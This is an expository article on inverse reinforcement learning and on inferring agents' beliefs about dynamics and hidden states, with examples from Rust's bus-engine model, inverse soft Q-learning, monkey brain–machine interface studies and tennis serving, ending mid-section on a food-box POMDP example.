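# Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, and what happens when the assumed model is wrong

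## Reasoning backwards from actions to goals and beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or an AI system.

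Someone who only wants to reproduce behaviour can copy it directly, as imitation learning does. Inferring the reward function takes more work, but an observer can then apply it to circumstances that nobody has recorded. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of economic and machine-learning work on the problem, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records hold little evidence of what people would do under a lower tax. Economists therefore used data from the high-tax years to estimate what Danish car owners value, then computed how owners with those values would behave under other tax rates. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Its recommendations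 improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. A driver who takes the long way round may enjoy the scenery, or may think that the short way is closed. Most IRL methods assume that the driver knows which roads are open. Extended versions try to infer the driver's beliefs along with the goals.

Several disciplines came to this problem separately. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces "inverse optimal control" to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman in 1964, and "inverse reinforcement learning" to the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 1998. Between those dates, the economist John Rust built a method for estimating the goals behind a sequence of choices, in the field economists now call dynamic discrete choice. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave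 the first algorithms for the machine-learning version. They wanted to explain the behaviour of natural systems, such as animals, and to supply reward functions for artificial ones. Cognitive scientists then proposed that people do something similar whenever they watch one another act, and called it inverse planning.

### A small decision problem

All these approaches first need a forward model, which is an account of how an agent with given goals and beliefs would act. The usual one is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) gives a small example. Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, he either kept the engine running with routine maintenance or replaced it with a rebuilt one.

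| Part | Meaning | In Zurcher's case |
|---|---|---|
| State, $s$ | Whatever about the present matters for what comes next | Miles on the engine since the last replacement |
| Action, $a$ | What the agent can choose | Keep or replace |
| Dynamics, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action | After "keep", the month adds under 5,000 miles (probability 0.35), 5,000 to 10,000 (0.64) or more (0.01); after "replace", the count restarts from zero |
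| Reward, $r(s,a)$ | The score for taking an action in a state | Minus the month's operating costs, and minus the price of an engine if Zurcher replaces it |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | The weight on next period's reward relative to this period's, between 0 and 1 | 0.9999 a month in Rust's forward-looking model |
| Policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$ | The probability of each action in each state | The chance that Zurcher replaces an engine at a given mileage |

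"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy is the agent's solution to the decision problem and the only entry in the table that an observer learns by watching the agent choose.

A good choice has to weigh the future. A new engine is expensive this month and saves money for years. The value of an action, written $Q$, therefore adds the immediate reward to the discounted value $V$ of wherever the action is likely to lead:

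$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

If mileage were all that mattered and Zurcher always took the action with the higher $Q$, there would be one mileage at which every engine came out. The maintenance records rule this out: engines came out at anything from about 82,000 to about 387,000 miles. Rust's explanation was that Zurcher knew things that the records left out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or a shop with no free service bay. In the model, these considerations add a random amount to the value of each action, drawn afresh every month. Rust gave the random amounts a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel or extreme value distribution, because it leads to a simple formula. To anyone who cannot see the extra considerations, the agent's choices follow the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit:

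$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the random amounts. An agent whose choices follow this rule is Boltzmann-rational: it picks better actions more often, but not always. The value of a state then satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')}{\sigma}\right)$$

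$V$ appears on both sides of the equation because the value of today's state depends on the value of tomorrow's. As long as $\gamma$ is below 1, exactly one $V$ solves the equation, and a computer can find it by starting with a guess and repeatedly substituting the latest estimate into the right-hand side.

Suppose two actions have values 1 and 0, and $\sigma$ is 1. The exponentials are 2.718 and 1, so the agent takes the better action with probability 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73. Halving $\sigma$ raises this probability to 0.88, and doubling it lowers the probability to 0.62. The value of the state is log 3.718, or about 1.31. This is more than the 1 the agent would get from always taking the better action, because the unrecorded considerations sometimes favour the worse action and the agent can then switch to it.

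An observer who sees the split of 0.73 to 0.27 can reverse the calculation and use log(0.73/0.27) to infer that the two values differ by 1, in units of $\sigma$. The observer cannot tell whether the values are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10, because adding the same amount to both doesn't change the choice probabilities. In Rust's bus study, the choices didn't determine the level or scale of Zurcher's costs, so Rust set operating costs at zero miles to zero and used actual repair bills to convert the rest into dollars.

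### One formula, two derivations

In 2010, machine-learning researcher Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy IRL, which leads to the same equations without assuming any hidden considerations. They described behaviour by the running totals of certain features, such as a driver's minutes in traffic or miles of motorway. Many policies produce the same totals on average, and they chose the most random of these in order to assume no more structure than the data require. That policy follows the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

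The algorithm finds the weights iteratively. It starts from a guess, solves the soft Bellman equation, and computes the feature totals that the resulting policy would accumulate. It then raises the weight on any feature whose total is higher for the demonstrator than for the model, lowers the weight if the total is lower, and repeats until the totals match. Rawat and Rust point out that the size of each correction, the demonstrator's total minus the model's, is also the slope of the likelihood that an economist would maximize to fit a logit model of the same choices. Maximum causal entropy IRL and dynamic discrete choice with extreme value shocks therefore give the same estimates from the same data.

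The two fields still interpret the randomness differently. In economics, the agent always does what is best given everything it knows, and its behaviour looks random only to an outside observer. In the entropy version, the policy itself is random, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people have any reason to care about the entropy of their own behaviour. The difference has little effect on the calculations, and under both interpretations the researcher has to decide which dynamics the agent assumes when it plans.

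### Turning the model round

Going from a policy back to what produced it is a matter of Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that reward function would have acted as this one did. For a record $D$ of states and actions:

$$P(r \mid D) \;\propto\; P(r)\prod_t \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)$$

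The symbol $\propto$ means that the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced this Bayesian form of IRL in 2007, though their model of the agent differs slightly from the equations above. Their agent chooses by the softmax rule but does not foresee its own mistakes, so it plans as though it will always take the best action later on. It would value the state in the worked example at 1, whereas the soft Bellman equation gives 1.31.

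Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used the same rule to explain how people understand each other. They showed volunteers animated figures moving through simple mazes, asked what each figure was heading for, and compared the answers with Bayesian calculations. The calculations gave each step a penalty proportional to its length, so an efficient figure would take the shortest path, and a detour around a nearby object was evidence that the figure wanted something else. The volunteers' judgements fitted the calculations well enough for Baker and colleagues to conclude that, at least in mazes, people infer goals in an approximately rational way.

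Suppose a woman leaves home one evening and walks to a café that closed an hour earlier. Steinhardt and Evans use this example in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum to show what can go wrong; the numbers here are invented. An observer initially thinks she is equally likely to want coffee or a walk. Staying at home is worth 0 either way. Setting out is worth 1 if she wants a walk, and −1 if she wants coffee and knows the café is shut. With $\sigma = 1$, she sets out with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Since she did set out, an observer who assumes she knew the café was shut puts the probability that she wants a walk at 0.73.

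That calculation leaves out the obvious explanation, which is that she wanted coffee and thought the café was open. Setting out is worth 1 to someone with that desire and belief, just as it is to someone who wants a walk. An observer who expects nine in ten coffee-seekers not to know about the early closing gives "wants coffee" a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 0.68. The probability that the woman wanted a walk drops to 0.52, so the trip now provides almost no evidence about her tastes.

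### What the standard model takes for granted

The assumption that the agent knows the real dynamics is easy to miss because the dynamics cancel in one part of the Bayesian calculation but not in another. The probability of a record includes the probability of each state transition, for instance that a bus covered 6,000 miles in March. As *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, these factors are the same for every candidate reward function, so they cancel. The dynamics also appear inside $Q$, where they represent what the agent expects its actions to lead to, and there they do not cancel. Researchers normally use the real dynamics in $Q$. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, holds the transition probabilities fixed throughout its main analysis while it infers the reward.

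Rust's study shows this substitution. Its first stage used odometer readings to estimate the probabilities of different monthly mileages for a bus. Its second stage assumed that Zurcher's expectations matched those same probabilities, and estimated his costs on that basis. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. It is reasonable for a man with more than twenty years in bus maintenance. If Zurcher had overestimated future mileage, the cost estimates would have been distorted to fit his behaviour.

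Some newer IRL methods are "model-free", meaning they learn from recorded transitions without specifying the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust argue that these methods still implicitly assume that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, because they learn from the transitions that actually happened, whatever the agent expected.

Dropping the assumption means adding an unknown. If $\hat p$ stands for the agent's internal dynamics, the dynamics that it believes in, the observer now needs a prior over pairs:

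$$P(r, \hat p \mid D) \;\propto\; P(r, \hat p)\prod_t \pi_{r,\hat p}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A change in the agent's beliefs $\hat p$ can often make up for a change in its reward $r$, so quite different pairs $(\hat p, r)$ lead to the same policy.

### Two kinds of belief

An agent can be wrong about the current state of the world as well as about what its actions do. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may think the drug works, which is a mistake about dynamics (how the body responds to the pill). They may have reached for the wrong bottle, which is a mistake about the current state (which pill they are holding). Or they may have made no mistake and like the side effects. These explanations point to different goals, and we can't tell which is right from seeing the person take one pill.

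Even experienced people can have mistaken internal dynamics. Professional tennis players have hit many thousands of serves, but in a 2025 study cited by Rawat and Rust, Axel Anderson and colleagues argue that the players choose their serves suboptimally because they have distorted beliefs about how a serve's direction affects their chance of winning.

An ordinary MDP has no room for mistakes about the present, because its agent always sees the true state. The standard extension is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has all the parts of an MDP and adds observations: after each action the agent receives some signal $o$, whose probability $O(o \mid s',a)$ depends on the true state $s'$ and the action. The agent keeps a belief state $b$, a probability for each state it might be in, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

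$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s',a)\sum_{s} p(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

The sum estimates the current state of the world, allowing for changes since the agent last looked, and the factor in front adjusts that estimate for what the agent has just seen. The woman on her way to the café might start out 90 per cent sure that it is open. From the corner she sees a dark window. If an open café looks dark from there one time in ten, and a closed one eight times in ten, the products are 0.09 for "open" and 0.08 for "closed", so her confidence falls to about 53 per cent. She may well keep walking, but may turn back at the next discouraging sign.

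In a POMDP, the policy maps belief states, rather than states, to actions. This makes an observer's task much harder, because the belief state is invisible, changes whenever the agent sees something new, and cannot be reconstructed without some account of what the agent could see and when. In 2009, Baker and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the agents in their mazes see the whole maze, so that the agents' beliefs matched reality. In 2017, Baker and others published a model of observers who attribute possibly false beliefs to a POMDP planner.

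The distinction between the two kinds of belief depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem. Whether the drug works can be part of the dynamics, or it can be a hidden fact that the patient has a belief state about and could learn from experience. Researchers mostly keep the two apart for practical reasons. Belief states change from moment to moment, while researchers usually simplify by assuming that internal dynamics stay fixed during the observation period.

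### Too little information, or the wrong model

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, and researchers in that field took up IRL because what people want is not recorded anywhere. Steinhardt and Evans credit Russell with proposing IRL as a way for machines to learn human values, and stress that neither values nor beliefs are ever directly observed. Behaviour is plentiful by comparison, but what the method infers from it cannot be checked directly. An observer who predicts that someone will turn left can wait and see, but cannot look up that person's reward function afterwards and compare it with the inferred one.

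An inference can then fail in two ways, which need different remedies. The first is non-identifiability, where the observer's model of the agent is correct but even unlimited data of the available kind would not single out one answer. Ng and Russell identified this problem in early work on inverse reinforcement learning and called it degeneracy. For any observed policy, there is a large set of reward functions that make it optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same reward. The second is misspecification, where the real agent is not among those that the observer's model allows.

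Suppose an observer watches a series of people, each facing the closed café for the first time, who all want coffee and think it is open. About 73 in 100 will set out. An observer who allows that people may not know about the closing soon rules out that they want coffee and know the café is closed, because then only 27 in 100 would go. But "wants coffee, thinks it is open" and "wants a walk" predict the same behaviour, so the probability of the second settles at about 53 per cent. The observer is right to remain uncertain. A different sort of evidence would help, such as what people do when they find the door locked.

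The observer who assumes full knowledge has excluded the true explanation. After ten people, of whom seven set out, this observer is already 98 per cent sure that they are out for a walk, and more data of the same kind push this mistaken confidence closer to 100 per cent. The record shows no sign of the mistake, because "wants a walk" predicts the rate of departures perfectly.

The two failures can be hard to tell apart in practice, as Rust's bus study shows. Rust fitted the model once with a discount factor of 0.9999 and once with a discount factor of 0, which would mean that Zurcher looked no further than the current month. If costs are scaled to the average replacement bill of 8,062 dollars, the far-sighted version implies monthly operating costs that rise by about 2 dollars for every 5,000 miles on the engine. The short-sighted version implies a rise of about 78 dollars, because someone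 who ignores the future would replace an engine only if current costs rose steeply. Yet the two versions fit 8,156 monthly observations almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −6,055 and −6,062. That gap was enough for a statistical test to reject the short-sighted version on the pooled data, but on the 37 buses from 1975 alone, the same test fell just short of rejecting it at the 5 per cent level.

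## Inferring what an agent thinks its actions will do

An observer who already knows what an agent wants can hold the reward function fixed and estimate the agent's internal dynamics instead. Games, sports and laboratory tasks suit this approach, because the rules or the experimenter largely settle the goal. The calculation is Bayes' rule again, with beliefs as the only unknown:

$$P(\hat p \mid D, r) \;\propto\; P(\hat p)\prod_t \pi_{r,\hat p}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

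Suppose a man comes home to a house at 15 °C, wants it at 20 °C as soon as possible, and sets the thermostat to 25. An ordinary thermostat runs the heating at one rate until the room reaches the set temperature, so the higher setting saves him no time and later makes the room too hot. If he knows this, choosing 25 might be worth 1 less to him than choosing 20, and with $\sigma = 1$ he would choose 25 with probability 0.27. If he thinks the dial works like a tap, so that a higher setting heats the house faster, choosing 25 might be worth 1 more, and the probability is 0.73. An observer who starts out thinking the two beliefs equally likely would be 73 per cent sure after one evening that he holds the tap belief, and 95 per cent sure after three. This inference depends on the observer being right about his goal, since a man who likes his house at 25 °C would choose the same setting.

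In 2015, Anna Rafferty, Michelle LaMar and Thomas Griffiths used this kind of inference to find out what learners had misunderstood. An educational game gives its players a goal, so a strange move is a clue to what the player thinks it will do. The observer lists possible beliefs about the effects of actions and estimates which one the player holds. Rafferty and colleagues used these estimates to generate personalised hints and feedback. The observer can only choose among the listed beliefs, a restriction that Reddy, Dragan and Levine set out to remove in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018).

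### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues considered people who operate unfamiliar machinery, such as a remote-controlled robot arm. They may know exactly what they want and still fail because the arm doesn't respond as they expect. Most IRL methods treat these failures as random noise or as a known bias in planning. Reddy and colleagues assumed instead that the person acts almost optimally for a world with different dynamics, and tried to infer those dynamics.

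Inferring what a person thinks their actions will do means learning the transitions they expected, which may never have happened. The only evidence about these is the person's choice of actions. Engineers normally learn dynamics by fitting a model to recorded transitions (the state, the action taken and the state that followed), but here that would recover only the real dynamics.

The method, inverse soft Q-learning, starts with demonstrations on several tasks whose reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the observer knows. In a navigation problem, each task might be a different target. The observer writes the internal dynamics as a function $\hat p_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$, which might be a table of probabilities or a few physical constants. All the tasks share this function, because the person's beliefs about the controls don't change from task to task. Each task also has its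 own adjustable function $Q_{\theta_i}$, which gives the value the person places on each action in each state. The softmax rule, with $\sigma$ set to 1, turns these values into action probabilities $\pi_{\theta_i}(a \mid s)$.

So far, nothing connects the values to the beliefs. An algorithm could adjust $Q$ until it matched the person's choices perfectly and learn nothing about what they expected. The soft Bellman equation supplies the connection, because it gives the values that a Boltzmann-rational agent with beliefs $\hat p_\phi$ would have. The soft Bellman error measures how far a given $Q$ is from satisfying it:

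$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - \sum_{s'} \hat p_\phi(s' \mid s,a)\left[r_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\theta_i}(s')\right]$$

The reward here can depend on the next state $s'$, so the reward the person expects from an action also depends on what they think the action will do. If the error is zero for every state and action, $Q$ is exactly what someone with those beliefs and that goal would compute.

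One could solve the soft Bellman equation afresh for every candidate $\phi$ and see which candidate best predicts the choices, but this is slow or impossible when there are many states. Inverse soft Q-learning adjusts the values and the beliefs together, by minimising a single cost:

$$c(\theta,\phi) = -\sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

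The first term is small when the values predict the actions in $D_i$, the demonstrations for task $i$, and the second is small when the values follow from the beliefs. The constant $\rho$ is the weight on the second term. If it is too low, the algorithm can fit the actions better by choosing values that no consistent set of beliefs would produce.

Two approximations extend the method to continuous states, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. The algorithm can't check the Bellman error at infinitely many states, so it checks a sample that it collects by taking random actions in the real environment. It also assumes the person expects one definite outcome from each action, which reduces the sum over next states to a single term. Throughout, Reddy and colleagues assume the person's beliefs stay the same. They think this is reasonable for someone who has had some practice with a system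 and still finds it unintuitive.

### Why one task is not enough

Even when the goal is known, an agent's behaviour may fit more than one set of beliefs about what its actions do. Reddy and colleagues point out that with demonstrations on a single task, the fitted dynamics may simply predict the best possible next state every time. The person would then be taken to believe that the button they pressed would move them straight to the target, and that any other button, pressed anywhere else, would do the same.

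Under the softmax rule, someone who believed that every button led to the target would press buttons at random, since all would be equally good. The data can rule out this belief if the person clearly prefers some buttons. But the fitted dynamics can still match those preferences if the preferred buttons lead to the target and the others lead somewhere worse. Such dynamics predict the person's actions on this task but are useless for any other.

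Observing more tasks helps because the same beliefs have to explain the agent's behaviour in all of them. Suppose the target is at the right-hand edge of a grid and a player keeps pressing "left". The player may think that "left" moves one cell to the right, or that it jumps to the right-hand edge. If the next target is the cell immediately to the player's right, the player would press "left" again under the first belief but some other button under the second.

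In a grid of 49 cells with four actions, a fully general table of beliefs about where actions lead has, by a rough count, 192 free probabilities for each cell. Each action has 48, and the 49th follows from the rest. One task supplies at most three independent numbers per cell, because the four action probabilities add up to 1. Even if each cell were the target in a separate task, the choices would supply at most 147 numbers per cell, so parts of the table could remain undetermined.

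Reddy and colleagues therefore also tried restricting the beliefs themselves. Their "action intent" prior assumes that whatever a person expects from an action is something that some real action could bring about:

$$\hat p_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a^{\text{int}}} p(s' \mid s,a^{\text{int}})\, f_\phi(a^{\text{int}} \mid s,a)$$

Here $p$ is the real dynamics, $a$ is the button the person pressed, and $a^{\text{int}}$ is the button they would have pressed if they had understood the controls. The algorithm now estimates $f_\phi$, the probability that someone who presses "left" wants the effect of "up", "down", "left" or "right", instead of estimating where the person thinks "left" leads among all 49 cells. This cuts the number of unknowns per cell from 192 to 12.

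The restriction suits people who mix up the controls. It would exclude someone who misunderstands the physics, such as a driver who expects a car on ice to stop the moment they brake, because no real action stops the car that quickly.

### Tests on simulated users

The researchers choose a simulated user's beliefs, so they can check whether the algorithm recovers them. The first test used a seven-by-seven grid in which any cell could be the target, with 1,000 demonstrations per task. One simulated user confused the four buttons in the same way everywhere. Another confused them differently in different parts of the grid, so it might think "left" moved down in the top half and right in the bottom half. Both acted almost optimally given what they believed.

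The algorithm's estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and a consistent mix-up was much easier to learn than one that changed from place to place. The action intent prior helped with the consistent mix-up, but Reddy and colleagues report that its effect on the other kind varied.

The second test drew on a cognitive science study which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they predict how objects move. The simulated user had to steer a point to a target with four arrow keys. Each key press changed the point's velocity, and the point kept drifting afterwards. The user believed that each press moved the point directly, without inertia, so they would overshoot, turn back and overshoot again, or drift out of bounds. A linear model with eight parameters described how position and velocity changed from one moment to the next. From the failed attempts,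 the algorithm correctly set the parameters for inertia to zero and those for direct control of movement to one.

Both tests had a further stage, in which a program used the inferred beliefs to help the user. Given the user's key press $a^h_t$, the program works out where the user expects to go, then takes the real action whose likely outcome is closest to that:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\hat p_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t, a^h_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_t,a)\right)$$

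$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The program doesn't need to know the user's target, because it can work out where the user wants to be next from the key press and the inferred beliefs. With this help, the user in the second test mostly steered straight to the target.

In a third test, Reddy and colleagues measured how a user's mistaken beliefs affect the reward function that ordinary IRL infers. The simulated user again had the buttons consistently mixed up, but this time the observer didn't know the reward. They scored each method by training a new policy on the inferred reward function and measuring how much true reward it collected. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, but it recovered accurate rewards when it used the internal dynamics that inverse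 soft Q-learning had already estimated.

Reddy and colleagues also tried estimating rewards and beliefs together, using a variant of Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD). Michael Herman and colleagues had introduced SERD in 2016 to get more out of limited data by fitting one model of the dynamics to both the recorded transitions and the user's actions. The variant dropped SERD's assumption that the user's beliefs were correct. It did better than a random policy but much worse than the two-stage approach, and much of that gap is probably due to the information the two-stage approach got from tasks with known rewards. Inverse soft Q-learning can in principle run with unknown rewards too, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct internal dynamics too difficult to learn.

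### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

The last experiment involved people, whose beliefs nobody had programmed. They played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites was a separate task. After a short practice period, twelve people each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Some began with assistance and some without, so that practice would not favour either condition.

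The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues had no formula for the physics and could only observe it by running the game. They drew 100 random combinations of the settings and had the algorithm estimate a weight for each combination. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so they then searched over game speed alone.

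Without assistance, people often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. The inferred internal dynamics had a slower game speed than the real game, which means weaker forces and slower motion, and the players' actions would have been closer to optimal under those dynamics. When a program translated their key presses as described above, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They switched between actions 84 times a minute on average, compared with 18 without assistance, which let them steady the craft. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

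Reddy and colleagues say that these improvements give them confidence in the inferred beliefs, but acknowledge that they have no ground truth to compare the beliefs with. The evidence is indirect, and assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have made it easier to land whatever the player believed about gravity. The experiment compared assistance only with no assistance. Comparing it with a program that simply damped the controls, or with one that worked from deliberately wrong beliefs, would have been a better test.

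A player who understands the physics but reacts slowly, firing the engine half a second late, could also look like someone who thinks the game runs more slowly than it does. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but fall back on a simpler model because they can't plan with the real one fast enough. The estimated game speed would then describe how people plan under pressure, and they might give a different answer if asked how fast the craft falls.

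The beliefs in these experiments were also simple. Reddy and colleagues say their continuous tasks had at most seven dynamics parameters, although their appendix lists eight for the steering task. They expected larger models to need better restrictions than the two they had tried. Rawat and Rust describe neural-network methods for inferring rewards that can handle high-dimensional states, but these methods don't estimate mistaken beliefs about the dynamics.

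### Monkeys moving a cursor

A brain–machine interface lets an animal or person control a device through recorded brain activity. It is useful for studying internal dynamics, or how the user thinks the device responds to commands, because the experimenter sets the real dynamics and therefore knows them. In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) estimated a monkey's internal dynamics from its control of such an interface. They found that these differed from the real dynamics and explained the monkey's neural commands significantly better than the real dynamics did.

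The same researchers gave a fuller account two years later. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor to targets on a screen. Electrodes recorded from tens of neurons in the motor cortex, and a linear formula converted the activity into movement:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t + b$$

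Here $x_t$ is the cursor's position and velocity, $u_t$ is the recorded neural activity, and the experimenters chose $A$, $B$ and $b$. They assumed that the monkey's internal dynamics had the same form but separate parameters, $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde b$, which they estimated.

The monkey sees the cursor with a delay of 100 to 133 milliseconds, so it has to predict where the cursor is now. The method, internal model estimation, starts from the last position the monkey could have seen and applies the internal dynamics to the commands it has sent since. It then assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target from the predicted position. This assumption serves as the known reward function, and the algorithm searches for the $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde b$ that best fit it. The monkeys did seem to predict the cursor's position, since their commands pointed most accurately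 at the target when Golub and colleagues measured them from the cursor's current position, which the animals could not yet see.

The monkeys reached nearly every target, in under a second on average, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout route. On trials not used for fitting, the inferred internal dynamics explained 70 per cent of one monkey's aiming errors and 59 per cent of the other's. Activity that had sent the cursor the wrong way would usually have sent it straight to the target if the interface had worked as the monkey apparently expected.

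A flexible model can find patterns in noise, so Golub and colleagues scrambled the neural activity in a way that left the cursor's movements unchanged. The effect disappeared, as it did when they fitted the model to the cursor's movements without the neural recordings. The movements alone were too coarse a record of what the monkey was trying to do, and most observers of people, firms or animals have only that kind of record.

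The best evidence came from 36 experiments with one monkey, in which the researchers changed the interface partway through, altering $B$ so that some of the neurons pushed the cursor in new directions. The inferred internal dynamics gradually moved towards the new mapping, and moved back when the old one was restored, though a mismatch remained throughout. The Lunar Lander study had no comparable test of whether the estimate follows a known change in the world.

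"Belief" may not be the right word for what the method found. A reviewer, in comments published by *eLife*, observed that if the inferred mapping explains so many of the errors, the experimenters could have used it to drive the cursor and got much better performance. To the reviewer, the straightforward conclusion was that they had found the mapping they should have used from the start. Golub and colleagues checked some other explanations. The monkeys could produce movement in practically every direction, so the errors didn't come from an inability to generate the right activity, and simulated noise did not reproduce the result. Still, the fitted mapping most directly shows which way the monkey was trying to move the cursor. Calling it the monkey's belief about the interface also assumes that the monkey produced its neural activity because it expected that activity to work.

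### Tennis players' beliefs about their serves

A tennis server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right, or at the body. Good servers vary the direction so that the receiver can't anticipate it. Game theory predicts that if both players play as well as they can, every direction will give the server the same chance of winning the point. If one direction were better, the server should use it more until the receiver adjusted.

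Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, tested this with point-by-point records that volunteers had compiled from professional matches. They concentrated on ten pairings of top players on hard courts, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves for each. They used the outcomes to estimate how likely a serve in each direction was to land in, and how likely the server was to win the point if it did, allowing for the score and the directions of the two previous first serves. The chances of winning differed by direction. If Nadal had always picked the best direction, by these estimates, he would have won 91.5 per cent of his service games against Djokovic instead of 71 per cent, at least until Djokovic adapted.

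To find out why the players didn't do this, Anderson and colleagues assumed that each server wants to win and chooses directions by a softmax rule, then estimated the probabilities each server had in mind. The model had 32 parameters for these beliefs and one for the randomness of the choices, which was estimated to be very low. A server who varies direction with so little randomness must think the directions are about equally good, so the inferred beliefs were more even than the real chances.

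These estimates are a compromise between what the players seem to have believed and what actually happened, because the same 32 parameters had to fit both the choices and the outcomes of the serves. The choices alone could not have determined all 32, because a serve that is likely to land in but easy to return can be worth as much as a risky one that is hard to return. A server's preference between directions doesn't reveal which kind of serve they have in mind.

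Even in tennis, wanting to win can mean different things. Anderson and colleagues fitted three versions of the goal: winning the whole service game, winning the current point, and succeeding with the current serve, ignoring the second serve that follows a fault. The inferred beliefs depend on which goal is assumed. Nadal won 79 per cent of his service games against Roger Federer. If he was planning for the whole game, his choices imply beliefs under which he would win only 64 per cent. If he was thinking one point at a time, they imply 81 per cent, close to the actual figure.

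The version with whole-game planning fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. Planning for the point fitted best for four, and planning for the serve fitted best for three. For the other two, a purely descriptive model with no goal or beliefs fitted best. Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the players' shortfall in games won to mistaken beliefs rather than short-sighted planning, because a server who knew the real probabilities and thought only about the current point would win nearly as often as one who planned for the whole game.

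They acknowledge that a player may know things the records leave out, such as a sore shoulder, and that the best test would be to have professionals try the recommended strategies on court. They reply to the first point that strategies based only on public information would still have won more games on average, so hidden knowledge can't excuse the players' choices. That is a good argument that the players could have done better, but it doesn't establish what the players believed.

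Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, studies another part of the serve and infers what players want instead of what they believe. A hard, risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often, while a safer one leads to more rallies. Many professionals serve more cautiously than they would if they were maximising their chance of winning. Dupuy assumes that they know the probabilities and optimise perfectly, and infers that they enjoy winning rallies. The estimates show this taste in 119 of 151 players, and it is statistically significant for 76 of them. Without it, a player's chance of winning a match would rise by 2.4 percentage points, worth about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

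Dupuy supports this reading with interviews in which players talk about enjoying themselves, and with the observation that top players spend about 90 per cent of their training time on rallies. The serves alone can't show whether players prefer winning in a rally or overestimate their chance of doing so. In Dupuy's model, a player picks the level of risk that maximises the chance of winning outright plus a weight times the chance of winning in a rally. A weight of 1.1 could mean that the player values a rally win 10 per cent more than any other win. It could equally mean that the player only cares about winning and overestimates the chance of winning in a rally by 10 per cent. Both players would maximise the same formula, so they would hit the same serves.

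## Inferring beliefs about what the agent cannot see

An animal looking for food often can't tell whether there is any until it has spent effort checking. Its behaviour depends on its belief state, which changes with everything it sees, hears or finds, and even while it waits. To explain the animal's choices, an observer has to follow these changes from moment to moment.

Internal dynamics still matter because they determine how the belief state changes. Two animals can see the same evidence and reach different conclusions if they assume food appears at different rates. The observer therefore usually estimates a few fixed quantities, such as the rate the animal assumes, and works out the changing beliefs from those.

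### A box that may hold food

Suppose food arrives in a closed box at random and stays there until an animal opens it. The animal has just emptied the box, and thinks that food arrives with probability $\lambda$ in each time step. After $n$ steps, the probability it gives to food being there is

$$b_n = 1-(1-\lambda)^n$$

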